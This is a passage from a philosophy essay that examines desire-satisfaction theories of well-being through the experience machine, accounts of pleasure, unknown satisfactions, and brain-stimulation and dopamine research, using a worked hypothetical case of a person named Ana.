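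But a global version doesn't automatically avoid the count. Hemmerich points out that it limits which desires matter without settling how to combine them, and Heathwood notes that even Parfit's version adds up the values of satisfied and frustrated global desires. Ana might want a life of real friendship, a life that feels good and a life in which she seems to be a successful writer. These are all desires about her whole life, but we would still have to weigh them against each other. We avoid the count only if she has a single ranking of whole lives and we go by that.

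Wanting a life also differs from being satisfied with it. In the machine, Ana would say she was very satisfied, because she would believe that she had friends and readers. But if she wanted a life with real friends, her desire would still be frustrated. So the global version keeps her out only if it depends on whether she has the life she wants, rather than on how satisfied she feels with the life she believes she has.

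Even then, the desire theory keeps out only the people who want to stay out. Bramble thinks this is a problem for desire theories of every kind. Some people say they would be happy to get into the machine. Bramble thinks we react by judging that they are mistaken about what is good for them, and not necessarily because they misunderstand their own preferences. He therefore suggests treating the machine as an objection to both hedonism and desire theories.

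Bramble calls such people rare, but 16% of the students who read Nozick's original version accepted the machine. Some of them probably hadn't thought about what they would lose, and a desire theorist can say they were mistaken. It is much harder to say this about someone who has thought carefully and doesn't care whether her friends or successes are real. The real friends and successes she would lack in the machine have no appeal for her, and Railton's idea about alienation makes it hard to see why lacking them would be bad *for her*. A desire theorist should probably accept that she would be better off inside. This makes it tempting for everyone else to become more like her, and in their second argument Lowe and Stenberg ask whether a desire theorist should want to form a desire for the machine.

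## What pleasure is

The experience machine deceives Ana about her friends and readers, but the pleasure it gives her is real. That pleasure added 5 to her total because feeling good was on her list of desires. It is less clear what a desire theorist should think about a pleasure that someone doesn't want, such as one another person forces on her, and the answer depends on what pleasure is.

### Feeling and wanting

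On the felt-quality account, an experience is pleasant because of how it feels. *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure* (Bramble 2013) defends a version on which every pleasant experience contains a distinctive kind of feeling. On the desire account, an experience is pleasant because the person wants to be having it.

The felt-quality account seems closer to common sense. Bramble points out that we hate headaches because they hurt. On the desire account, a headache hurts because we want not to feel it, which seems backwards.

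But pleasures feel very different. Parfit compares the pleasure of a drink when one is very thirsty with the pleasures of music, of a tragedy and of knowing that one's child is happy, and he finds no distinctive quality that they share. Bramble replies that people are poor judges of their own experience. He borrows an example from Daniel Haybron, in which someone has stopped noticing a whining refrigerator. When the noise stops, she realises that it had been making her experience unpleasant. Perhaps all pleasures share a feeling that we similarly fail to notice. This weakens the objection, but she discovered the refrigerator's effect when the noise stopped, and we have made no comparable discovery of a feeling that all pleasures share.

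Parfit thinks that what pleasures have in common is that we want them while we experience them, and that a pleasure is greater the more we want it. He calls the resulting theory of well-being preference-hedonism. Suppose someone knows what it would be like to go to a party or to stay at home with *King Lear*, and prefers *King Lear*. According to preference-hedonism, she has a better evening at home, though Parfit admits that it stretches the word to say she gets more "pleasure" from it.

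The desire account also explains why pleasure and pain are opposites, since wanting a sensation and wanting not to have it are clearly opposed. *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire* (Heathwood, 2006) points out that a difference in feeling isn't enough to make two sensations opposites. A middle C on a piano and an F sharp on a banjo feel different but aren't opposed. The strengths of these desires can also be compared, which anyone who subtracts pains from pleasures needs to assume.

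Heathwood concludes that a sensation is a pleasure at a given time if and only if the person wants, at that time and for its own sake, that this particular sensation be occurring. The person must want the sensation for its own sake because someone who cleans a cut with alcohol may want to feel the sting as a sign that the alcohol is working, but the sting isn't a pleasure. She must also want the sensation while she has it. Heathwood longed for Froot Loops, a cereal he had loved as a child, but when he tasted them again they were far too sweet and he stopped wanting the taste. Finally, the desire must be about that very sensation. If someone is smelling roses without realising it and wishes he could smell roses, he gets no pleasure from the smell.

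On Heathwood's account, there are pleasures only if people can want what they already have. Some philosophers, including Aquinas, deny that this is possible. But a man whose dirty car is out in the rain may well want it to be there, because the rain is washing it. Heathwood adds that even if "want" is the wrong word, we can obviously favour things we already have, and this is all he means.

Fred Feldman's objection is harder to answer. He imagines a researcher who makes himself dizzy to study dizziness and after a while wants the feeling for its own sake, though he may still find it unpleasant. Heathwood replies that if the researcher is attracted to the feeling itself, he likes it and so finds it pleasant. Enjoying dizziness would be strange, but no stranger than wanting it for its own sake. Heathwood himself enjoys the burning taste of a vindaloo, which his mother finds painful.

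This reply works only because Heathwood uses "desire" for an attitude that already involves attraction. If mere urges counted as desires, someone might strongly desire a sensation that she didn't like at all. Brain experiments suggest that people can have such urges, so a desire theorist of pleasure can't treat every kind of wanting alike.

### Recent doubts about the desire account

Pallies, in *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, asks whether the desire that makes an experience pleasant has a feeling of its own. If it doesn't, two people's experiences could feel exactly alike even though only one of them was enjoying herself. If it does, pleasures may have a feeling in common after all, which would remove the main objection to the felt-quality account. A defender of the desire account could accept that the desire has its own feeling and still explain why pleasure and pain are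 opposites, but it would then be much harder to say what she and Bramble disagree about.

Kinakin (2026), in *Why representationalists can't be desire theorists (and vice versa)*, argues that the account conflicts with representationalism, a popular theory of consciousness which holds that how an experience feels is entirely a matter of what it represents. On this view, when we try to attend to our experience of honey, we notice only the sweetness of the honey and never the experience itself. But on the desire account, a taste is pleasant because we want to be having that experience, and Kinakin argues that this is plausible only if we are directly aware of the experience. One could reply that we only *believe* we are having the experience we want, but it is hard to accept that the pleasantness of a dessert consists in a belief. This is a serious problem for anyone who holds both views, though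 someone who finds the desire account convincing could take it as a reason to reject representationalism.

In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers argues for a third view, that pleasure represents something as having adaptive value (roughly, as being good for the organism) and is neither a basic feeling nor a desire. He thinks pleasure has a subtle feeling when conscious but can also be unconscious, as when the gut sends the brain reward signals about sugar and fat. It would be odd for a desire theorist of well-being to count such a signal as a benefit in itself, since the person doesn't know about it and has no attitude towards it.

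Unconscious pleasures would be a problem for Heathwood, because he requires the person to be directly acquainted with the sensation. But he allows that she may not know that she *wants* it, so she may have a pleasure without knowing that it is one. Ventham (2021) also defends a desire account in *Attitudinal Theories of Pleasure and De Re Desires*, and examines unconscious desires. Perhaps the woman with the refrigerator wanted the noise to stop all along. This fits her relief when it does stop, though one might wonder how she could have had a desire about a noise she couldn't hear even when she tried.

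None of these arguments refutes the desire account of pleasure, but they show that a desire theorist of well-being shouldn't assume it. She can consistently accept either account.

### Pleasures that someone refuses

Christoph Fehige and Ulla Wessels discuss a case in which Jeremy imposes pleasant fantasies on someone who has always refused to have them. Has he done her any good?

On the felt-quality account, the fantasies may feel good even if she doesn't want them in any way. A desire theorist would then give the pleasure no weight and count only her frustrated wish not to have the fantasies. On the desire account, she can't enjoy the fantasies without wanting to be having them while they last. Every pleasure is then a satisfied desire, so a desire theorist must give it some weight.

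Her pleasure may still not outweigh her aversion to the fantasies. Suppose she wants the experience for how it feels, with strength 4, but also wants, with strength 7, not to have such fantasies at all. Her total from the episode is 4 − 7 = −3. On the felt-quality account it could be −7. If she would still refuse the fantasies while enjoying them, and not for anyone else's sake, her aversion is presumably the stronger desire, and Jeremy has made her worse off on either account. The accounts differ on whether the episode was good for her overall only if the pleasure outweighs her aversion, or if she had no view about the fantasies and still doesn't care about them. Even if the pleasure does outweigh her aversion, Jeremy may have wronged her, because benefiting someone doesn't give him permission to interfere with her mind.

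Bramble thinks that unwanted pleasures can be good for people, and he uses them as counterexamples to Railton's idea that what is good for someone must appeal to her. They would be counterexamples to the desire theory too. In one of his examples, a grumpy old man called Tom despises the Beatles. His wife keeps playing their records, and one day he is horrified to find himself tapping his toes and enjoying "Please Please Me". The enjoyment does seem good for him in one respect. But the desire account explains this easily. Tom wants not to be someone who enjoys the Beatles, but he also wants to be hearing what he is hearing, and his toe-tapping is some evidence of this second desire.

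It is harder to find a hidden desire in Bramble's other example. Dick, a retired colonel, considers love weak and worthless. When his long-lost daughter returns, he feels glimmers of closeness to her and wishes "in every part of his being" that he didn't. Bramble thinks these feelings could be the best things that ever happen to Dick. On the desire account, they aren't pleasures unless Dick is wrong about what he wants. If they are pleasures because of how they feel, a desire theorist has to say they do him no good in themselves.

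Perhaps we think Dick benefits because we expect him to change his mind. Most people in his position would soon be glad that their daughter was back. If we imagine that he never comes to like the feeling and would always choose to be rid of it, it is much less clear that the feeling is good *for him*. Railton's point about alienation applies here as much as it does to work or religion.

On the desire theory, therefore, if a person wants a feeling while she has it, it makes no difference to her well-being whether a friend, a drug or a machine produced it. Bramble, a hedonist, holds by contrast that a pleasure adds nothing in itself to a person's lifetime well-being if it only repeats one she has had before. On this view, a machine that gave her the same pleasure every morning would soon stop benefiting her, except by putting her in a better mood for other things. A desire theorist who adds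 up satisfactions can't say this, because the thousandth pleasure counts as much as the first if the person wants it as much.

### Facts that a person never learns

Every pleasure affects how someone's life seems to her, but many satisfied desires don't. In Derek Parfit's example, he wants a stranger to recover from an illness, and the stranger does, but Parfit never hears of it. Shelly Kagan imagines being so fond of prime numbers that he hopes the number of atoms in the universe is prime. If it is, his desire is satisfied, but it is absurd to think this makes his life better.

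Parfit's solution was to count only desires about one's own life. Forrester argues that this misidentifies the problem. He imagines an author in a repressive country who wants most of all for people in his field to read his book. A friend smuggles the manuscript abroad and publishes it to great acclaim, but the news never reaches the author. The author's desire was about his own life, yet Forrester thinks he benefits no more than Parfit does from the stranger's recovery. If Parfit or the author did hear the news, each would seem better off. So the problem may be that they don't know, rather than what their desires are about. This is the case for an awareness requirement, on which a satisfaction counts only if the person is aware of it.

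Another explanation is that people also want to *know* that they have got what they want. The author's desire for readers is satisfied but his desire to know about them is frustrated, so it isn't surprising that he seems no better off. Forrester objects that this gives the wrong results when the desire to know is weak. Suppose two people in different universes each hope, with strength 10, that the number of atoms in their universe is prime, and want, with strength 1, to know that it is. Neither ever finds out. If the number is prime only in the first person's universe, their totals are 10 − 1 = 9 and −10 − 1 = −11, but it is hard to believe that the first person is so much better off.

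Forrester also mentions a dog that wants its owner to be home while she is hiding in the bathroom. The dog presumably has no concept of knowledge, so it can't want to know that she is home. But it seems to benefit only when it finds her. This is good reason to think people's desires for knowledge aren't the whole explanation.

### When the two theories become one

Heathwood accepts an awareness requirement but weakens it to belief, which need not be true. On the theory he calls subjective desire satisfactionism, a person is better off when she wants something and believes that she has it, and worse off when she wants something and believes that she doesn't. Each benefit or harm is as great as the desire is strong, and her total well-being is their sum.

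This deals with some of the cases about time. For thirty years, the man who wanted rock at his fiftieth birthday benefits from believing he will get it. Once his tastes change, he benefits from believing he will get easy listening. When the day comes, it is best to play easy listening, and nobody has to weigh the earlier wish against the later one. Nothing that happens after a person's death affects her well-being, but while she is alive it is good for her to believe that people will carry out her wishes.

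Heathwood then argues that this is a form of hedonism. The kind of pleasure he has in mind is being pleased *that* something is the case, which needn't involve any pleasant sensation. Someone may be pleased that her team won without feeling anything in particular. His argument has three steps:

1. According to the best form of hedonism, well-being consists in being pleased that things are the case, for their own sake.
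2. To be pleased that something is the case just is to want it for its own sake and believe that it is the case.
3. So, according to the best form of hedonism, well-being consists in wanting things for their own sake and believing that one has them.

The conclusion is the desire theory Heathwood has just described. He thinks the two theories are the same theory, not just theories that agree about every life, because the second step is supposed to be true by definition. He also thinks the theory gains support because hedonists and desire theorists can reach it independently.

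The second step requires belief because Parfit can't be pleased about a recovery he hasn't heard of. It doesn't require the belief to be true because people can be pleased about things that haven't happened, as Al Gore was when he briefly thought he had won the presidency. Heathwood argues that an unexpected massage isn't a counterexample, because the person who enjoys it starts to want it as soon as she feels it, even though she didn't want it beforehand. Flossing isn't a counterexample either. Heathwood wants to floss and knows that he is flossing, but he takes no pleasure in it because he wants to do it only for the sake of his teeth.

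It is harder to see why we should explain pleasure by desire instead of explaining desire by pleasure, as Fehige does. Heathwood argues that nobody can be pleased about something without believing that it is so, and that this would be mysterious if pleasure and belief were separate attitudes, but not if belief is part of being pleased. This shows at most that pleasure has parts. Someone could agree that belief is one part and still think that the other is a feeling of gladness, not a desire.

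### Ana in the machine again

In the experience machine, Ana believes that she has friends and readers and that she feels good, so on Heathwood's theory her total is 8 + 6 + 5 = 19. Outside, she knows the facts, so her total is still −3. The usual desire theory gave her −9 in the machine. Counting her beliefs instead of the facts therefore raises her total there by 28 and gives her a strong reason to enter the machine.

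Heathwood accepts this kind of result. He thinks a deceived life can be high in well-being, and that we judge it badly because it lacks other things we value, such as dignity. This may explain why we wouldn't admire Ana's life in the machine. It is less convincing for the deceived businessman, since what seems wrong with his life is that something bad has happened to *him*.

For those who aren't persuaded, Heathwood suggests making satisfactions worth more when the person's belief is true. He notes that hedonists can make the same change, so the theories would still be identical. But a modest bonus wouldn't make Ana better off outside. If truth doubled the value of a satisfaction, her total would be 16 − 6 − 5 = 5 outside and 8 + 6 + 10 = 24 inside, where her good feeling is real and so counts double. She would be better off outside only if the bonus multiplied true satisfactions by more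 than eight.

Forrester thinks Heathwood has given up what made the desire theory attractive. People who try to improve their lives are usually trying to change the world, not their opinion of it. But if believing that a desire is satisfied is enough to benefit someone, the easiest way to benefit may often be self-deception. Someone who wants to be a good father, for example, could persuade himself that he already is one instead of working at it for years.

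Requiring the belief to be *true* doesn't entirely solve this problem. A person could still raise her total by irrationally assuming that all her desires were satisfied, because some of those beliefs would be true. Forrester therefore requires awareness, which he regards as a conscious kind of knowledge. On his view, a person benefits only if she wants something, has it and is aware that she has what she wants.

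### Undiscovered betrayal

Forrester gives conditions for when a satisfied desire benefits someone, but they don't cover whether a frustrated desire can harm her without her knowledge. One of his examples suggests that it can't. Lois Lane wants to kiss Superman and wants, equally strongly, not to kiss Clark Kent. She kisses Superman, not knowing that he is Kent. Forrester thinks she is well off at first and becomes worse off when she learns the truth.

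Suppose a man has a desire of strength 8 that his wife not deceive him. She deceives him, and he never finds out. The table compares his result with Ana's total in the machine. Outside the machine, Ana's total is −3 on every version.

| What counts | The deceived husband | Ana in the machine |
|---|---|---|
| The facts, known or not | −8 | −9 |
| What the person believes | +8 | +19 |
| Only what the person is aware of | 0 | +5 |
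| Satisfactions she is aware of, and all frustrations | −8 | −9 |

Even if the theory requires both truth and awareness, Ana can still be better off in the machine. Her imaginary friends and readers do her no good, but if frustrations count only when she is aware of them, lacking real ones does her no harm either. She still gets the 5 for feeling good, and she escapes the disappointments she had outside.

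It is hard to accept that the husband is no worse off in his marriage until he learns the truth. Thomas Nagel pointed out in 1970 that discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed. James Griffin, whom Heathwood quotes, thinks that someone can be worse off for being cheated out of an inheritance he never expected. Bramble disagrees, and again doubts that people could go without real love for years and feel no difference. But a single well-hidden deception needn't change anything the husband experiences.

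The last row of the table doesn't really preserve Forrester's verdict about the author. It counts the betrayal and gives the author nothing for readers he never hears of, but if an unknown failure harms someone, preventing it must help him. If the author's desire for readers has strength 10 and nobody reads the book, his total is −10, whether he knows it or not. If people do read it, his total is 0. So having readers makes him better off by 10, even though he never learns of them.

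A desire theorist therefore has to say either that the betrayal and the publication both make a difference while they remain unknown, or that neither does. The betrayal seems the clearer case, and counting it is also what keeps Ana out of the machine. Kagan's example of the atoms shows that the theorist shouldn't count every unknown fact that someone has a wish about, so she still needs something like Parfit's restriction to desires about one's own life, even though its boundary is vague. She can then admit that the author's life went better than he knew.

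## Electrical stimulation of the brain

An electrode in the brain can give a person a pleasant feeling without deceiving her about anything. She may know exactly what she is doing and what she is missing, so the question here is whether she wants the feeling, not whether unknown facts can affect her well-being. Rats and people sometimes work very hard for brain stimulation, but later experiments on dopamine made it much less safe to infer from this that they want it badly and that it must be very good for them.

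### Rats at the pedal

James Olds discovered the effect by accident. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he was giving a rat brief shocks through an electrode in its brain when he noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last one. Olds and Milner then tested rats that could deliver the current themselves (*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, 1954). According to SimpleStudy's revision notes on the paper, rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the midline at the front of the brain, spent more than 75% of their time responding when this produced current and less than 22% when it didn't.

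Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, described the method in more detail. Even if the pedal did nothing, a rat stepped on it about 25 times in its first hour in the box, because it was in front of the only opening, and at most about five times an hour after that. If each step sent up to half a second of current to a rewarding part of its brain, the rat stepped on the pedal at least 200 times in the first hour. Rates of about 5,000 an hour were common with electrodes towards the back of the hypothalamus, and the highest rate at any site was about 7,000.

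Olds wondered whether this was just a compulsion that rats develop in a small box, so he made them run through a maze to reach the pedal. On the first day, their first run took over 100 seconds on average. By the fourth day, their first run took 12 seconds, although they hadn't yet felt any current that day. In another experiment, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever and then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more stimulations at another. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks for this than rats that had gone a day without food endured for food. One rat stimulated itself more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then continued at the same rate.

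Rats sought stimulation less persistently at some sites. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed the pedal about 1,000 times when it had access for only one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours, apparently because it was sated.

If we measure the strength of a desire by what an animal will endure or give up to satisfy it, many of these rats had very strong desires for the current, and the desire theory seems to imply that it did them a great deal of good. Olds thought they found it pleasurable. But rats would also run mazes and cross grids for something they craved without enjoying, and they can't report whether they enjoyed the current.

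### Heath's patients

People can describe what the stimulation feels like, but the best-known human experiments are hard to trust and even harder to defend. Physicians at Tulane University in New Orleans began stimulating patients' brains in 1950, at first to treat schizophrenia. They stimulated about 100 patients over three decades, according to *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (2000).

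Robert Heath, who led the work, let some of the patients stimulate themselves. One, a man with narcolepsy, carried a small stimulator for 17 weeks, with a counter that recorded how often he pressed each button. According to an account by the brain researcher José Delgado, reproduced in HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, the man's favourite button stimulated the septal area and made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm. But he never reached one, and he often felt impatient and anxious. Heath concluded in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), a study of two patients, that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

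Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, describe a 24-year-old they called B-19, who had epilepsy and had been hospitalized repeatedly for suicidal depression. Stimulation of his septal area made him feel pleasure, euphoria, confidence and sexual motivation. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* reports that he pressed the button that triggered the stimulation 1,200, 1,500 and 900 times on three occasions, and that he protested when the researchers took the unit away. They then used the stimulation to get him to have sex with a female prostitute they had found for the purpose.

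The Tulane work received favourable publicity for almost twenty years, and sharp public criticism began only in the early 1970s. In the experiment on B-19, a suicidal patient, the researchers treated his homosexuality as a disorder and used his pleasure to try to change him. Koivuniemi and Otto (2014), in *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”*, examine another experiment by Heath's group, from 1963. The researchers put electrodes in eight parts of a man's brain and varied which of them a lever and a button would activate. They did not report that he had consented. Koivuniemi and Otto call it mind control when someone intentionally changes a person's behaviour by stimulating his brain without his consent, and they conclude that this experiment qualifies.

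The ethical problems also make the evidence less reliable. B-19 depended on doctors who planned to make use of his euphoria, and he may have told them what they hoped to hear. His protests when they took the unit away are harder to dismiss, but he might have protested just as much if he craved the stimulation without enjoying it.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had put an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. She kept the current at three quarters of its maximum, with short bursts at full strength, though these never brought her to orgasm. At her worst she did this all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene, and carried on despite episodes of abnormally rapid heartbeat. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger that turned the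 dial. At times she begged someone to limit her access to the device, but each time she soon demanded it back. In the end she had frequent anxiety attacks and did almost nothing but stimulate herself. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case history.

She and the man with narcolepsy both seem to have enjoyed the current somewhat. But it also kept them wanting something they never got from it, and we can infer very little about how much they enjoyed it from how much they used it.

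### Wanting and liking

Neuroscientists used to think that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward system, produced pleasure. In the 1980s Kent Berridge tried to confirm this in rats. He needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on how hard the rats would work, so he watched their faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do.

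*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes experiments on dopamine in rats. Drugs that block dopamine made no difference to the rats' reactions to sweetness. The researchers then used a toxin to destroy 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they still licked their lips normally when a sweet solution was put into their mouths. They could also learn to dislike the taste, and then they gaped at it. In other experiments, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food but didn't make them react to it with any more pleasure.

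Berridge concluded that dopamine produces "wanting" but not "liking". He uses quotation marks because he means brain processes that can occur without conscious feeling. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) also distinguishes "wanting" from ordinary desires that involve beliefs and plans. "Wanting" usually just makes those desires more urgent, but an addict can sincerely want to give up a drug and still "want" it intensely whenever he sees a syringe.

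The human evidence fits this fairly well. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward, but not how much they say they like it. Parkinson's patients, who are short of dopamine, can be apathetic about food and still give milkshakes normal ratings. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They felt no effect from either and said that both were worthless, yet they kept pressing the cocaine button more. They often insisted that they had been trying the two equally.

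According to *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* (2024), later studies indicate that stimulating the hypothalamus produces "wanting" and not necessarily pleasure, so the rats may have pressed the pedal without enjoying the stimulation. But *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) argues that wanting normally depends on how rewarding a thing is, so we shouldn't conclude that wanting and pleasure usually occur separately. The paper also argues that the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine. An electrode in the reward system is that kind of interference, so we should be especially cautious about inferring enjoyment from behaviour in these experiments.

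Interfering with these systems can also give people new desires. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* (2017) mentions a 64-year-old man who began treatment with deep brain stimulation, which delivers current through an implanted electrode. Two days after the operation he was attacking staff and trying to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression rose and fell with the strength of the current.

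Drugs that imitate dopamine can have a similar effect. In *True vignettes* (2026), a woman taking one of them went to buy a vacuum cleaner and found the machines very interesting. She bought a second so that she wouldn't have to carry the first upstairs, another for her son and a small handheld one. She still looks at vacuum cleaners whenever she visits a department store. A woman with Parkinson's disease in *A qualitative study exploring the clinical phenomenology and impact of hypersexuality* (2024) was masturbating up to ten times a day. The release excited her but didn't satisfy her, because it only made her want more.

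### Which kind of desire matters

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man, now usually called Radio Man, who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off. Quinn couldn't see how this disposition gave the man any reason to turn on radios. If it doesn't, turning them on presumably does him no good either, since people have some reason to do what is good for them. But if a disposition to do something counts as a desire to do it, the desire theory implies that each radio he turns on benefits him, and that turning on enough of them would make him very well off.

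Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, replies that "desire" has two senses, which he illustrates with a story from Justin Gosling. After a morning's work, Gosling longs to go for a walk, but he gets a note from a depressed acquaintance and reluctantly visits him instead. Gosling can truthfully say that he didn't want to go. Yet nobody forced him, so there must also be a sense in which he wanted to visit the man more than he wanted to walk.

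Heathwood distinguishes two senses of desire. A behavioural desire is just a disposition to act so as to get something, and its strength depends on what the person would choose. A person has a genuine-attraction desire for something only if it appeals to her, so that she feels at least some enthusiasm for it, and the desire is as strong as that appeal. Heathwood argues that only genuine-attraction desires matter for well-being. Radio Man is disposed to turn on radios but has no enthusiasm for them, so on this view turning them on doesn't benefit him.

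This does more than exclude Radio Man. It also fits Railton's thought that what is good for a person must be something she would find compelling or attractive, since a person can be disposed to do something without being attracted to it. The Parkinson's patients support it too. An apathetic man who would never fetch himself a milkshake, but who enjoys one when a nurse brings it, surely benefits from it. His behavioural desire for the milkshake may be close to zero, so a theory that counted only such desires would imply that it does him almost no good. Heathwood leaves open whether someone can be attracted to a thing without being at all disposed to seek it, but the rats without dopamine suggest that this is possible.

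The distinction also changes how we should measure a desire's strength. Heathwood borrows Fred Feldman's example of Lois, who looks at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum and thinks how horrible it would be if a dinosaur ate her. She would pay more to prevent this than to get almost anything else she wants that day. But she knows it can't happen, and the thought doesn't bother her. If we measured the strength of her desire by what she would pay, merely having the thought would benefit her hugely. So a person's willingness to pay for something can be a very poor guide to how much good it does her, and the same goes for a rat's willingness to cross a grid.

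A possible objection is that Heathwood excludes too much. He considers a perfectly calm being that plays chess to win, though nothing ever appeals to it. Winning may still seem better for it than losing. Heathwood suspects that we are imagining someone like Spock in *Star Trek*, who has more feelings than he lets on. He seems right that if winning really holds no appeal for the being and losing wouldn't bother it, it is hard to see what the being gains by winning.

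Cravings are harder to classify. Heathwood describes a smoker who spends a month resisting cigarettes because he knows they cause cancer. Heathwood counts the man's cravings as genuine-attraction desires and his wish to quit as behavioural, which explains why the month was so bad for him even though he did what he most wanted in the behavioural sense. But Berridge's work suggests that someone can crave a thing without liking it when he gets it. Such a craving is urgent and hard to ignore, unlike the chess player's cool aim, and one could easily mistake the urgency for appeal.

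On Heathwood's view, anyone who is attracted to something and believes she has it is pleased about it. So if a person gets what she craved, knows that she has it, and takes no pleasure in it, then she isn't attracted to it at that moment, however hard she worked for it. Since a desire counts only if she has it when she gets its object, getting the thing does her no good in itself. If the craving was unpleasant, she may still benefit from its end, but that benefit is relief from something bad.

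### What the current is worth

The low dose of cocaine did the users in the experiment no good, because they felt nothing and didn't know they were choosing it when they pressed the button. An electrode likewise does a person no good if it makes her press a button without making the result appeal to her. If the rats in the hypothalamus experiments were like this, pressing 5,000 times an hour did them no more good than turning on 5,000 radios would do Radio Man.

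If someone enjoys the current and is glad to be feeling it, the desire theory implies that it benefits her to some extent. If B-19's reports were honest, the current was good for him while it lasted, though this doesn't justify what Moan and Heath did to him. The theory doesn't discount such pleasure because it came from a wire. But on this theory, a person's well-being also depends on everything else she wants. The woman with the thalamic electrode presumably wanted to be a decent mother or wife, to be healthy and not to be anxious, and she lost all of this for a sensation that kept stopping short of satisfaction. She was very likely worse off overall.

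Suppose Ana gets a similar wire. It makes her feel good whenever she uses it, and she uses it so much that she loses all her friends. If her desires stay as they were, her total is −8 − 6 + 5 = −9, compared with −3 without the wire. The usual desire theory gave her the same total in the experience machine, but only because it counted facts she didn't know about. On Heathwood's theory, which counts beliefs, her total in the machine was +19. With the wire, she knows that her friends have gone and that nobody has read her book, so her total is −9 on that theory as well.

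If she could use the wire for an hour in the evening and keep her friends, and if that hour were enough to satisfy her desire to feel good, her total would be 8 − 6 + 5 = +7, and she should have the wire put in. Her friendships make the difference, because on this theory nothing is wrong with the wire itself.

### Turning up the desire

But a wire may also change Ana's desires. If it raises the strength of her desire for the feeling from 5 to 30, her total becomes −8 − 6 + 30 = +16, so she is much better off than she was at −3. Yet she has lost all her friends and wants them as much as ever, nobody has read her book, and the feeling may be no better than before. Any strength above 11 would make the wire worth having.

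If the wire were taken out and her friends came back, but the desire stayed at 30, her total would be 8 − 6 − 30 = −28. So once the wire is in, the theory implies that she should keep it, even though her total would have been −3 if it had never been put in.

A desire theorist can question how anyone knows that Ana's desire has a strength of 30. If the evidence is that she turns the dial all day, or would give up almost anything to continue, it shows at most that her behavioural desire is that strong. An electrode that acts on dopamine may well have increased her "wanting" without changing her liking. If the feeling appeals to her no more than it used to, the desire that counts towards her well-being still has a strength of 5, and her total is still −9. The theory has the same reason to ignore Radio Man's urge to turn on radios, so the discount isn't arbitrary.

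The desire may also be strong only some of the time. Robinson and Berridge point out that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system overreact to particular cues rather than stay constantly overactive, so "wanting" comes in bursts. Attraction could work similarly. If the feeling appealed to Ana with strength 30 for a quarter of the day and 5 for the rest, the average would be 7.5 + 3.75 = 11.25, and her total would be −2.75.

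However, neither reply helps if the feeling really appeals to her with strength 30 all day, which isn't far-fetched. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (2015) describes small "hotspots" in rats' brains where activity can increase their liking for sweetness as well as their "wanting", and a future surgeon might find the human equivalent.

It seems wrong to discount the extra strength just because a machine produced it. People don't choose most of their desires, and it would be strange if no artificially produced desire counted. If a drug or an electrode restored an apathetic patient's interest in seeing her grandchildren, their visits would surely be good for her again. Heathwood himself rejects any restriction to desires formed autonomously.

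Consent doesn't provide a better test. Koivuniemi and Otto discuss a man who received deep brain stimulation for anxiety. His anxiety didn't improve, but he became much less dependent on alcohol, a change nobody had asked him about. They argue that his doctors needed his consent before continuing the treatment for that purpose. This seems sensible, but he had probably already benefited without giving it. Likewise, if someone secretly turned up Ana's desire, he would wrong her, but satisfying the stronger desire could still do her good.

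Perhaps Ana would hate the craving, as the woman who begged for help apparently did. The theory should count this, but only counts it as one more frustrated desire. If she comes to wish, with strength 10, that she weren't so drawn to the feeling, her total falls from +16 to +6. The wish would need a strength above 19 to make her worse off than she was without the wire, and a sufficiently good surgeon could presumably remove it too.

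Measuring the *share* of Ana's desires that she satisfies, instead of the total, still implies that she is better off with the wire. Without it, she satisfies 8 out of 19 units of desire, or 42%. With it, she satisfies 30 out of 44, or 68%. Of the ways of adding up desires that Hemmerich lists, only the one that counts frustrations alone gives a different answer. On that measure, Ana scores −11 without the wire and −14 with it, however strongly she wants the feeling, as long as she has it. But on this measure, nothing could ever make her better off than having no desires at all.

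So if the appeal is real and lasting, the simple total gives no reason to discount it. How bad this is for the theory depends partly on what pleasure is. If an experience is more pleasant the more one wants to be having it, then the wire has made Ana's feeling six times as pleasant. A hedonist would have to rate the wire at least as highly, and losing her friends seems like a lot to give up for a very great pleasure. If pleasure is instead a distinctive feeling (the felt-quality account), she may feel exactly what she felt when her desire had a strength of 5. Her life would then have gone from −9 to +16 without her feeling any better or getting anything new that she wanted. That is much harder to believe, and a desire theorist who holds the felt-quality account has to accept it.

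## Addiction and the value of extra satisfied desires

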